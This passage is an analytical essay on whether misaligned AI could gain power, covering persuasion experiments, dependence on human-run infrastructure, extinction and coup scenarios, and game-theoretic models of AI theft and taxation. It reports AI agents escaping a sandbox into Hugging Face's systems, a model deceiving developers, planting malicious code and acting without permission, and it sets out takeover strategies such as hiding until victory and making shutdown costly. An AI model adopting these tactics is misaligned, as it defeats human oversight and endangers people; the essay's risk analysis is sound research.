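If people judged AI systems accurately, they would be suspicious of a misaligned one, but it might talk them out of their suspicion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how persuasive AI is. Most of the research team work at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They ran four experiments, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

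In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human. They measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

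The human persuaders had a financial incentive to try hard. The best could win up to £1,000, and many also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did compared with the AI. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
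|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted opinion by about 13 points, more than any of the groups did. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. The debaters had eight hours of coaching in which to practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

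The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

People's own AI tools could supply information just as quickly. The researchers turned off copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. This was necessary for a clean comparison, but by Grace's standard, a persuasive AI should be compared with a person who has similar tools. The participants also had no AI of their own to check what they were told, and nobody argued the other side. In a real dispute over whether to give an AI more authority, its opponents would probably have AI tools to check its claims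 and people to argue against it.

They might need that help, because people on their own were bad at spotting falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard a higher share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. A dishonest AI might therefore win as much trust in a short conversation as an honest one.

The fourth experiment used real money. After a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 professional fundraisers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, although each person had only £1 to give.

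Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. Most of them had taken part about ten months earlier. The AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

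Holding authority for years is much harder than changing a stranger's opinion for an afternoon. A president or a chief executive needs large numbers of people to keep obeying after they have seen the results, and to believe that everyone else will keep obeying too. Participants in the persuasion experiment were also paid to take part in the conversation and faced no consequences for being wrong. The researchers note that identity checks may keep an AI from reaching the people it wants to persuade, and that an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts. An official deciding whether to connect an AI to a power grid could turn to colleagues she had known for years.

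But some decisions need only one successful conversation. If the official connects the AI and changes her mind ten months later, it may be too late to disconnect it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar danger, that misaligned systems might sway the people who audit them. The researchers also don't know whether the effect of repeated conversations would last or build up. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so an AI could have many chances to persuade the same person.

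A patient AI might earn people's trust without persuading anyone, simply by doing excellent work for years. People trust doctors and banks largely because of their records, and this usually works, because those who have behaved well for decades rarely have a secret reason to stop. A misaligned AI might have such a reason. While it depended on people's approval, it would behave just as an aligned system would, so people could not tell from its record what it would do once it no longer needed them. The Tlaxcaltecs had a comparable problem with Cortés, because they could learn little from his usefulness as an ally about how Spain would treat them after the war.

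People may also trust AI more than it deserves because they misjudge it, even if the AI isn't scheming. The Live Science opinion article *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* warns that executives may mistake fluent writing for reliable work and dismiss staff before AI can replace them. The article considers influence, rather than physical force, the most likely way for advanced AI to gain control. But it also stresses that people choose what to give AI control over, so careless choices are as much of a concern as manipulation.

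### Can an AI do without permission?

An AI might also take access that nobody agreed to give it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had not agreed to this, but withholding consent protects a computer system only if its security can keep intruders out.

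The incident is weaker evidence that AI can do without trust altogether. OpenAI had given the agents their task and the computers they ran on, so they began with access that people had granted them. They also gained access to one company's systems, which is much less power than being able to give orders that people will follow. An intruder can steal or destroy what it finds, but to run a hospital or an army it needs staff who cooperate, or machines that can replace them.

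An AI can also get around consent by deceiving people into agreeing to something they don't understand. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes invented identities to deceive developers and tried to get malicious code into open-source software, which anyone may read and propose changes to. It completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it recognised that it didn't have permission for an action but went ahead because the action was harmless, by its reasoning, or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

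The tests harmed no real person or system. AISI ran them without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. We can't tell from the other runs how often human caution would stop such an agent, since the attack could fail for many reasons. But the attempts at deception suggest why consent still matters. Open-source maintainers decide which changes to accept, and an agent would have no reason to deceive them if it didn't need their agreement. A maintainer who refuses suspicious code blocks that attempt, but an agent can approach many projects and may need only one careless maintainer.

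People responded to the summer's incidents by giving the systems less freedom. According to Mint, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system to catch misbehaving agents sooner and required its engineers to use stronger safeguards in tests. In September it paused training its most capable models after another agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Bloomberg reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

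An AI that takes access without permission therefore risks losing access it already has. That risk should discourage a system that plans ahead, unless it expects to win outright or escape notice. It deters a system less if the system cares only about finishing its current task. The restrictions also fell largely on later models, so they would deter an agent only if it cared what happened to its successors.

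People reacted quickly, but the pause in training was brief, and OpenAI was soon selling a more capable model. Live Science expects a much bigger reaction if AI causes something like the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Governments might then demand a pause, or force companies to put more of their resources into safety. Those measures would help with a disaster that people survive and can trace to its cause, but much less with a system that stayed hidden until nobody could take its access away. OpenAI could restrict its agents in 2026 because they still depended on computers that the company controlled.

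## What would AI need from people to keep running, and would that restrain it?

An AI that escaped its developers' control would still need electricity, cooling and working chips, all of which people supply. This might restrain even an AI that nobody trusts, because if it disabled humanity, it would soon stop running too. How much this would restrain it depends on what people could refuse to do for it and how long it would need them.

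### A day, a year and a decade

A data centre needs a constant supply of electricity. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the fuel on site typically lasts one to three days. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A single rack of modern AI hardware can draw more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as forty electric kettles, so it has to shut down within minutes if its cooling stops. Software manages most of the power and cooling on an ordinary day, but people have to make the repairs when a pump leaks or a storm brings down a power line.

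Parts wear out over a year. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Most had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Staff had to intervene in a major way only three times, because software restarted the job and worked around the faulty machines.

Working around faults uses up spare machines. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 90% would still work after one year and about 35% after ten. The data center would probably fail sooner, because one broken cooling system can stop thousands of working chips.

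To keep running for a decade, an AI needs new chips and the industries that produce them. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys many of them from specialists elsewhere. Power grids need new transformers, and buyers have recently had to wait years for them. These industries depend on mines, refineries, ports and the farms that feed all the workers.

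Much of the knowledge needed to make chips is held by workers in particular places. When the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it already owned the designs and had built such factories before. It still postponed production because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, and sent technicians from Taiwan.

Machines already do some of the physical work. Robots carry silicon wafers around chip factories, and driverless trucks haul ore in Australian mines. People still do most of the irregular jobs, such as tracing an unfamiliar fault or replacing a seal in a cramped space. An AI might therefore run for a day without human help, but it would lose capacity over a year and could not replace its hardware over a decade.

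### When could AI manage alone?

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "AGI". Her test, described in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, is whether AI systems and their machines would keep multiplying if a plague killed everyone.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that AI could keep running without people within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in Asterisk, thinks it could take 50 years or more because robots and self-driving cars have improved more slowly than people expected, according to PulseAugur's short summary of the debate, *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*.

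Lee's comparison is a fair warning about physical work, but human engineers set the pace of those projects. If AI takes over the engineering, past delays may be a poor guide to future ones, though building the robot factories would still take time.

Self-sufficiency is hard to achieve because every essential job has to get done. If keeping the system going takes 1,000 kinds of work and AI can do 990 of them, the lack of the other ten could still stop it. Stockpiles would make this less of a problem. An AI with ten years' supply of a part that only people can make has ten years to learn how to make it.

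*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research institute RAND Corporation, says it is plausible that somebody will soon create a generally capable robot. It notes that developers are training "foundation models" for robots on text and images together, much as they trained chatbots, though many problems remain. It also cites a forecast that humanoid robots could be widely used within a decade.

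An AI wouldn't need to build all these robots itself. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update could make millions of robots bought for homes, roads and businesses serve an enemy, including a misaligned AI. They add that people trained to repair infrastructure might be scarce if robots had taken over that work. People would then depend on robots for repairs that AI now needs people to do.

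Even with good robots, an AI would endanger itself by attacking people. AI Impacts, the research project Grace wrote for, points out that killing the people who run the grid and make the chips would destroy the system that keeps the AI running. The AI could hope to do their jobs, but without practice it would be risking its future on untested skills. Capable robot hands wouldn't be enough, since human hands can do nearly everything a chip factory requires and most people still couldn't run one.

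A cautious AI would therefore want to test whether its whole supply chain could run without people before it dispensed with them. Such a test would be hard to hide if the AI ran it, but companies might run it for the AI. They already have good commercial reasons to automate mines, power stations and factories, and each success would reduce the AI's need for people without looking like part of a plot.

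### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another RAND team, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, asked what an AI would need to kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and that they counted only the death of every human as extinction.

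They examined three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, people are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.
- **Engineered disease.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Several pathogens together could perhaps kill nearly everyone they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to hunt them down.
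- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The team couldn't rule out the disease scenario or say how likely it was. They called the gases a true extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis, but were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

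In every scenario, the AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
4. the ability to survive and keep operating without human maintainers

The last requirement matters because killing most people would not make humans extinct. The team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down while survivors remained in remote places. An AI that attacked before meeting that requirement would probably stop running before those survivors died.

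The study is more reassuring about nuclear weapons than about AI in general. The team looked mainly at one method at a time, and acknowledged that an attacker might combine them, for instance by using nuclear weapons on towns that had escaped a plague. Three people failed to think of a workable plan, which is limited evidence about a system that might be much better at planning. Vermeer accepts that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

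### Taking control is easier than killing everyone

Extinction is a much higher bar than takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps even comfortably, but lose all influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. An argument that some people would survive an attack doesn't show that they would still be in charge.

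Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the RAND team overlooked the possibility that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Once in control, it could order some people to kill others, or give a small group a false reason to build weapons. It wouldn't have to hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

This reply greatly weakens the argument that AI's need for maintainers would protect people. An AI that ruled people could make them maintain its data centres until it had built robots to do the work. Its need for living workers would be an obstacle to exterminating people but not to governing them. But the reply holds only if people would obey, and people have often disobeyed their rulers.

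### What rulers need from the ruled

The political scientist Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that all of a ruler's power comes from other people. He needs them to accept his authority and to supply their labour, skills and property. Even his ability to punish depends on police officers and soldiers who carry out his orders. People can withdraw this help by striking, refusing to pay taxes or deliberately doing their jobs badly. If enough of them do so for long enough, the ruler loses his power.

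Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920 is a standard example of people resisting a takeover by refusing to cooperate. Rebel troops occupied Berlin and the elected government fled. Workers then began a general strike, civil servants refused to follow the rebels' orders, and the central bank refused to give them money. The coup collapsed within days, although the rebels had most of the guns in the city.

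In a 2008 article and the 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested the idea on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for the violent ones. They think nonviolent campaigns attract more people because joining a strike takes less strength and is less risky than joining a guerrilla army. Large and varied crowds are also more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the soldiers facing them, who may then refuse to shoot.

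Critics of these figures point out that people may choose peaceful methods where a government is already weak, in which case the weakness would explain some of the success. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to correct for this, but no statistical adjustment can do so completely. Alexei Anisin has argued that the data leave out some failed campaigns and that many campaigns counted as nonviolent included riots. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of the nonviolent campaigns of the previous decade had succeeded, although violent ones did even worse.

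The social scientist Brian Martin argued that Sharp's theory divides the world too neatly into rulers and subjects, when most people are caught up in institutions they can't easily leave. A power station worker who dislikes the government still has to supply the hospital with electricity. The theory also applies better to rulers who want their subjects' labour than to those who want their land, because a strike is little use against an invader who would be happy to see the whole population leave.

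The central idea holds despite these criticisms, because even a government that defeats its protesters usually does so with the help of other people. An AI that took over tomorrow would need that help more than any dictator, since it couldn't even change a fuse without people. But people would have to know what they were resisting. Workers at a power station would have no reason to strike against an AI that sent them ordinary work orders through the usual company system.

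A general refusal would also hurt people badly. The grid that runs data centres also runs water pumps and hospitals, so shutting it down would kill people long before it permanently harmed an AI with copies in storage. Cutting off particular data centres would do much less harm to people, but they would need to know which ones the AI was using, and the guards would have to let them in.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

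In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The coup failed soon afterwards. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this kind of check, because a leader whose soldiers, officials and police were AI systems would not need thousands of people to cooperate.

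They are mainly concerned that a small group could use AI to seize power, and they describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A company executive might build secret loyalties into systems that the government then buys for its army. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons that nobody else could match.

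A coup of this kind would put a human in charge, so it wouldn't be an AI takeover. But a misaligned AI could exploit the same situation. If robots do the work of an army, whoever controls their software commands the army, and that might be an AI. An executive who secretly trains loyalty into a system might also produce a different loyalty from the one he intended.

People decide whether to build such an army. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check systems for secret loyalties, and avoid giving one small group sole access to the best models. These measures would help against a person plotting a coup, but a rule to refuse illegal orders would restrain a misaligned AI only to the extent that training had made the AI follow it.

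A robot army would also need spare parts, charging and ammunition, which human workers could withhold as long as they were the ones supplying them. But a coup can succeed in an afternoon, and a shortage of spare parts might take months to stop the robots. Once AI had armed robots, its dependence on people could therefore stop restraining it from sudden violence, well before it became self-sufficient.

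### Losing leverage slowly

People might also lose their leverage without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, that reason disappears, even if no laws change.

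The paper's argument doesn't require any AI to plan a takeover or even want power. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have. A government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies, whose views then matter more to it than those of voters without jobs. AI produces more of what people read and watch, which affects what they ask their governments to do. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, because people who have lost economic influence also have less political influence to protect what they have left.

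Governments funded by oil are a partial parallel. They depend less on their citizens' work, and many have been unresponsive to them. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Institutions that are strong before the money arrives may therefore survive it, which gives people a reason to strengthen them while human labour is still valuable.

Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work but have considerable power in most democracies, because they vote and own property. But younger people have reason to defend pensions, because they expect to retire one day. If nobody's labour were worth much, people would depend on AI systems to enforce property rights that didn't benefit those systems.

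Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI does not in itself disempower people, because they may still have the right to overrule it, other systems to replace it with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss of control becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way back. For example, a city that uses AI to run its buses can return to human planners if it still employs a few, but after thirty years it may have no one who knows how to do the work.

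One of Kulveit's co-authors, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks complete disempowerment followed by extinction may be more likely than not. The co-author also expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless people change course. The mechanism in Kulveit's paper is plausible without that estimate. But it depends heavily on AI replacing nearly all human work, because a few people can have great leverage if nobody else can do their jobs.

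Doing essential work gives people leverage only if they are hard to replace. American air traffic controllers did essential work, but when they went on strike in August 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept much of the system going with supervisors, military controllers and those who hadn't joined the strike. People who maintain AI hardware could be in the same position once robots can do the work even half as well.

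### Checkpoints on the way

If AI depends on people now and may not later, people should have several chances to stop it in between. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. They found it in books and newspapers rather than academic journals, and set it out formally so that they could assess it:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
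2. These include people deciding to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down when it becomes dangerous.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

It is supposed to follow that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way.

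The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent and tamperproof computer was "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-writers argued that a superintelligence would see that it needs people for energy and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once suggested that people would notice if an AI tried to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. He has since said that AI could be an existential threat, mainly because of people who misuse it.

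Swoboda and colleagues reject the argument because they think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists offer little protection. It would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks instead of waiting for someone to grant it access, and keep copies of itself in many places. It might also become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would cause widespread disruption.

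They put more hope in people deciding not to build a superintelligence, but they doubt that people would decide this. Developers would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous, which is hard because new abilities often surprise them and they understand little of how their models work. They would also have to agree to stop, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

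People can't count on noticing a loss of control over AI in time. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists detection and early warning among the main difficulties, and describes the risk as increasingly plausible but still unaddressed. The evidence about pauses needs updating because OpenAI briefly paused training in 2026, though it did so alone.

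Swoboda and colleagues' case against the later checkpoints is less convincing because it moves quickly from what a superintelligence could think of to what it could get. An AI can spend trading profits on chips only while people are making them. A hacker can take over a power station's computers but can't repair its turbine through them. Copies of an AI stored in ten countries are hard to find, but each needs a working computer to run. Swoboda and colleagues show that an AI might not need people's informed consent, but they don't show whether it could do without people's labour.

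A single decision can remove several of these checkpoints at once. A country that automates its economy to keep up with its rivals gives AI the robots it would need to survive, makes shutting AI down much more damaging, and leaves fewer people who could go on strike.

### Trade or theft?

The economist Henry Thompson thinks that even if people missed every checkpoint and a misaligned superintelligence became stronger than they were, they might still avoid the worst, because it could gain more by letting them produce than by ruining them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

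He begins with a world in which people can still punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people choose whether to do nothing or to pay the cost of punishing it, for example by limiting its electricity, and of taking the zinc back. Thompson uses letters, but some made-up numbers show how the game works:

| What happens | AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
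| AI buys the zinc | 6 | 6 |
| AI steals and people do nothing | 10 | −8 |
| AI steals and people punish it | −5 | −3 |

Economists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. If the AI has already stolen, people lose 3 by punishing it and 8 by doing nothing, so they punish it. The AI can predict this, so it compares −5 from stealing with 6 from buying, and buys the zinc even if it doesn't care about people.

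Now suppose that people would lose 12 by punishing the AI, perhaps because it helps run the power grid. They would rather lose 8 to theft, so they do nothing, and the AI steals because it gets 10 from stealing and only 6 from trading. In general, the AI trades only if people would lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft. An AI could therefore steal safely by making sure that people would lose a lot if they switched it off. It could also steal in small amounts. If people lose 1 from each theft and 3 from each punishment, punishing a single theft is never worthwhile, even though they would lose 100 from a hundred thefts.

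Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish and weakens people's position in three stages.

In this case, several equally powerful rival AIs control different areas, and people can move some of their production from one to another. An AI that takes everything gets 10 now but only 2 in each later period, because people leave. If it takes little enough that they stay, which Thompson calls skimming, it gets 6 every period. Buying the zinc would bring it only 1, so it never buys.

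The AI's choice depends on its patience. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a gain in the next period is worth to it now. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), where T is the amount it skims each period. Stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), where S is the first haul and s is what it gets in each period afterwards. Skimming is at least as good if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

With these numbers, the threshold for δ is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. An AI with a δ of 0.8 values skimming at 30 and stealing at 18, so it skims. With a δ of 0.3, skimming is worth about 8.6 and stealing about 10.9, so it takes everything.

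In the **single-ruler** case, one AI dominates and people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a bandit who settles down and robs the same people every year does better by leaving them enough to keep working. Here the AI taxes people instead of skimming. As with skimming, taking too much now leaves less to take later, but this time it's because people who have lost everything produce little, not because they leave.

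Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it doesn't grow old. But its patience also depends on how likely it thinks it is to stay in power. Suppose it values the next period at 0.95 but sees a 50% chance that people or a rival will remove it before then. Its effective δ is 0.475, just below the threshold, so it takes everything while it can. A credible human effort to regain control could therefore make a dominant AI more destructive. Thompson warns of a similar danger in designing AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed to make it safer.

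If the AI has only one chance to steal, it has no long-term stake in people and would take any surplus it found. But people move first and can produce only what they need to live on. Suppose stealing this small amount is worth 1 to the AI, ignoring people and using its time elsewhere is worth 3, and buying a full supply of zinc is worth 6. The zinc doesn't exist yet, so the AI would have to pay in advance and wait. If it values later delivery at 80% of immediate delivery, the deal is worth 4.8, which is more than 3, so it pays. If it values later delivery at only 40%, the deal is worth 2.4, so it leaves people alone, and they remain poor but unharmed. Either way, people do better than if they had produced a surplus for it to steal.

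Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is impatient. If any of these conditions is missing, the AI has a reason to restrain itself.

This is a useful correction to the idea that a stronger agent always takes everything, but it concerns how people would fare after a takeover, not whether one would happen. Under a single ruler, the AI keeps people alive because it profits from taxing them. Thompson acknowledges that his logic also covers slavery, in which a patient owner would provide food and healthcare to keep output high. Enslaving people in this way would be a takeover by any reasonable definition.

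### Would human output stay worth having?

Thompson assumes at every stage of his argument that people produce something the AI wants and would have to give up a lot to produce itself. He defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI could use an hour of its time either to make 100 tonnes of zinc or to design a spacecraft. People can make only one tonne of zinc in that time, but they can't design the spacecraft at all, so the AI gains by leaving the zinc to them.

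Comparative advantage implies that people would have something to trade with an AI, but they might not earn enough from it to stay alive. Workers need food, land and energy, which the AI could use for something else. If the resources that support one zinc miner could run a robot that mines five times as much, the AI would do better with the robot, even if the AI itself was busy with spacecraft. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers had tractors, but they needed feeding, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

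Thompson's model leaves out the option of replacing people. Suppose taxing them brings the AI 6 in each period, while robots on the same land would bring it 8 but cost 30 to build. With a discount factor of δ, taxation is worth 6/(1 − δ) and replacement is worth 8/(1 − δ) − 30. At a δ of 0.9, taxation is worth 60 and replacement 50. For a more patient AI with a δ of 0.95, taxation is worth 120 and replacement 130. Patience protects people in Thompson's model because it makes the AI care about their future output. Once the AI can replace them, patience makes replacement more attractive, because the AI gives more weight to the higher income that robots would bring in later periods.

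He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal from them, and if its activities harmed them, by polluting the air for instance, they might pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could offer. A self-sufficient AI wouldn't want their labour or money, and it could take their land. They might still promise not to sabotage its equipment, but that would matter only if they could do serious damage.

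Human output will probably stay valuable for as long as AI needs people to maintain its hardware. An AI that understood this would have good reason to keep people alive, but equally good reason to use their labour to build robots that could replace them.

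## Would large numbers of cooperating AI systems change the answer?

Most of the doubts so far apply to one AI system or a few. If people became powerful by sharing knowledge and dividing work in large groups, AI systems could do the same, and could form the groups much faster by copying themselves. Patel notes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, but that countries' average scores are strongly correlated with how well those countries do, because intelligent people make one another more productive. The national data are patchy, and prosperity raises test scores, so the effect may be smaller than it looks. Still, we can't infer much from one very clever person's modest income about what a million such people could do together.

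### How many copies?

Karnofsky made the best-known version of this argument in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagined an AI that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, but no better than a person. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so its developer could run a great many copies with the amount of computing power used to train it.

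Karnofsky adapted figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second to run. With the amount of computation used for training, the developer could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, or run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be more than a thousand times Google's staff and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

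Those figures describe a system that might arrive around 2036. Repeating the calculation for existing models involves some guesswork because the leading companies no longer publish the figures needed. Meta published them for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated the training computation for the more recent Grok 4. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token (a word or part of a word). The table assumes that each copy produces 50 tokens a second without a break. It also assumes that Grok 4 uses 100 billion parameters for each token, which is a guess.

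| | Karnofsky's example | Llama 3.1 (2024) | Grok 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (FLOP) | 10^30 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Running one copy (FLOP per second) | 10^14 | 4 × 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Copies for one year | 317 million | 30,000 | 1.6 million |

The two real models give far fewer copies, mainly because Karnofsky's training run is 2,000 times the size of Grok 4's. If the largest training runs quadrupled in size every year from 2025, they would reach the size of Karnofsky's in about five and a half years, provided developers could pay for them and get enough electricity.

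The results could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Chips usually work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train one, and the calculation leaves out the extra computation needed to read long documents. But a copy that never stops works more than four times as many hours a year as an employee does. If training took three months, the same machines could run four times as many copies at once, for as long as the owner paid to run them. Karnofsky's example depends mainly on the assumption that each copy is as useful as a person, and none of this makes a copy of Llama 3.1 that useful.

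A developer might also have no money left after training. Commenters on Karnofsky's post reply that investors who had paid for a speculative project would pay at least as much again once it had succeeded. Even so, running copies requires hardware. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanks for his help, points out that software can spread at no cost but hardware can't. He adds that a developer may gain more by using some of its chips to train a larger model than by running more copies of the old one.

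### From numbers to power

Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, until they number in the billions. Since people could shut down the servers, the AIs would first need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run computers safely. They might recruit people to rent one for them, or make a company's servers look busy with the company's work. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well, as people planning a revolution avoid small uprisings they would lose.

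Substantial AI workforces already exist. In September 2026, Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents running at any time, which happens to match the Llama figure. That number covers only one platform at one company, and nobody has published a reliable worldwide count.

Grace argues that besides the total amount of AI labour, we need to know how much of it comes from systems that pursue goals, how much of that serves the systems' own goals instead of their users', and how much of that goes into seizing power. Suppose a million copies are running and half of them pursue goals. If 1% of that half's work secretly serves their own goals, and a tenth of that is aimed at gaining power, then the labour spent on gaining power equals that of 500 copies working full time. With Karnofsky's 300 million copies and the same fractions, it would equal that of 150,000.

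Five hundred capable plotters could do great damage, but they would be a criminal organisation rather than a rival civilisation. Grace thinks people would get practice in dealing with such plots if AI did only a small part of the world's thinking for a long period. But the share of AI systems pursuing their own aims can change overnight. In Karnofsky's scenario, the systems do almost nothing towards those aims until they see a chance to win, and then nearly all of them join in. A low share today would be reassuring only if people could rule out that the systems were waiting for such a chance.

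### Would the copies cooperate?

Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would cooperate against people but doesn't try to show it, as *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects. He also says that a balance of power between AIs owned by different companies and governments would not help if the AIs sided with one another. That is true, but it makes the assumption even more important.

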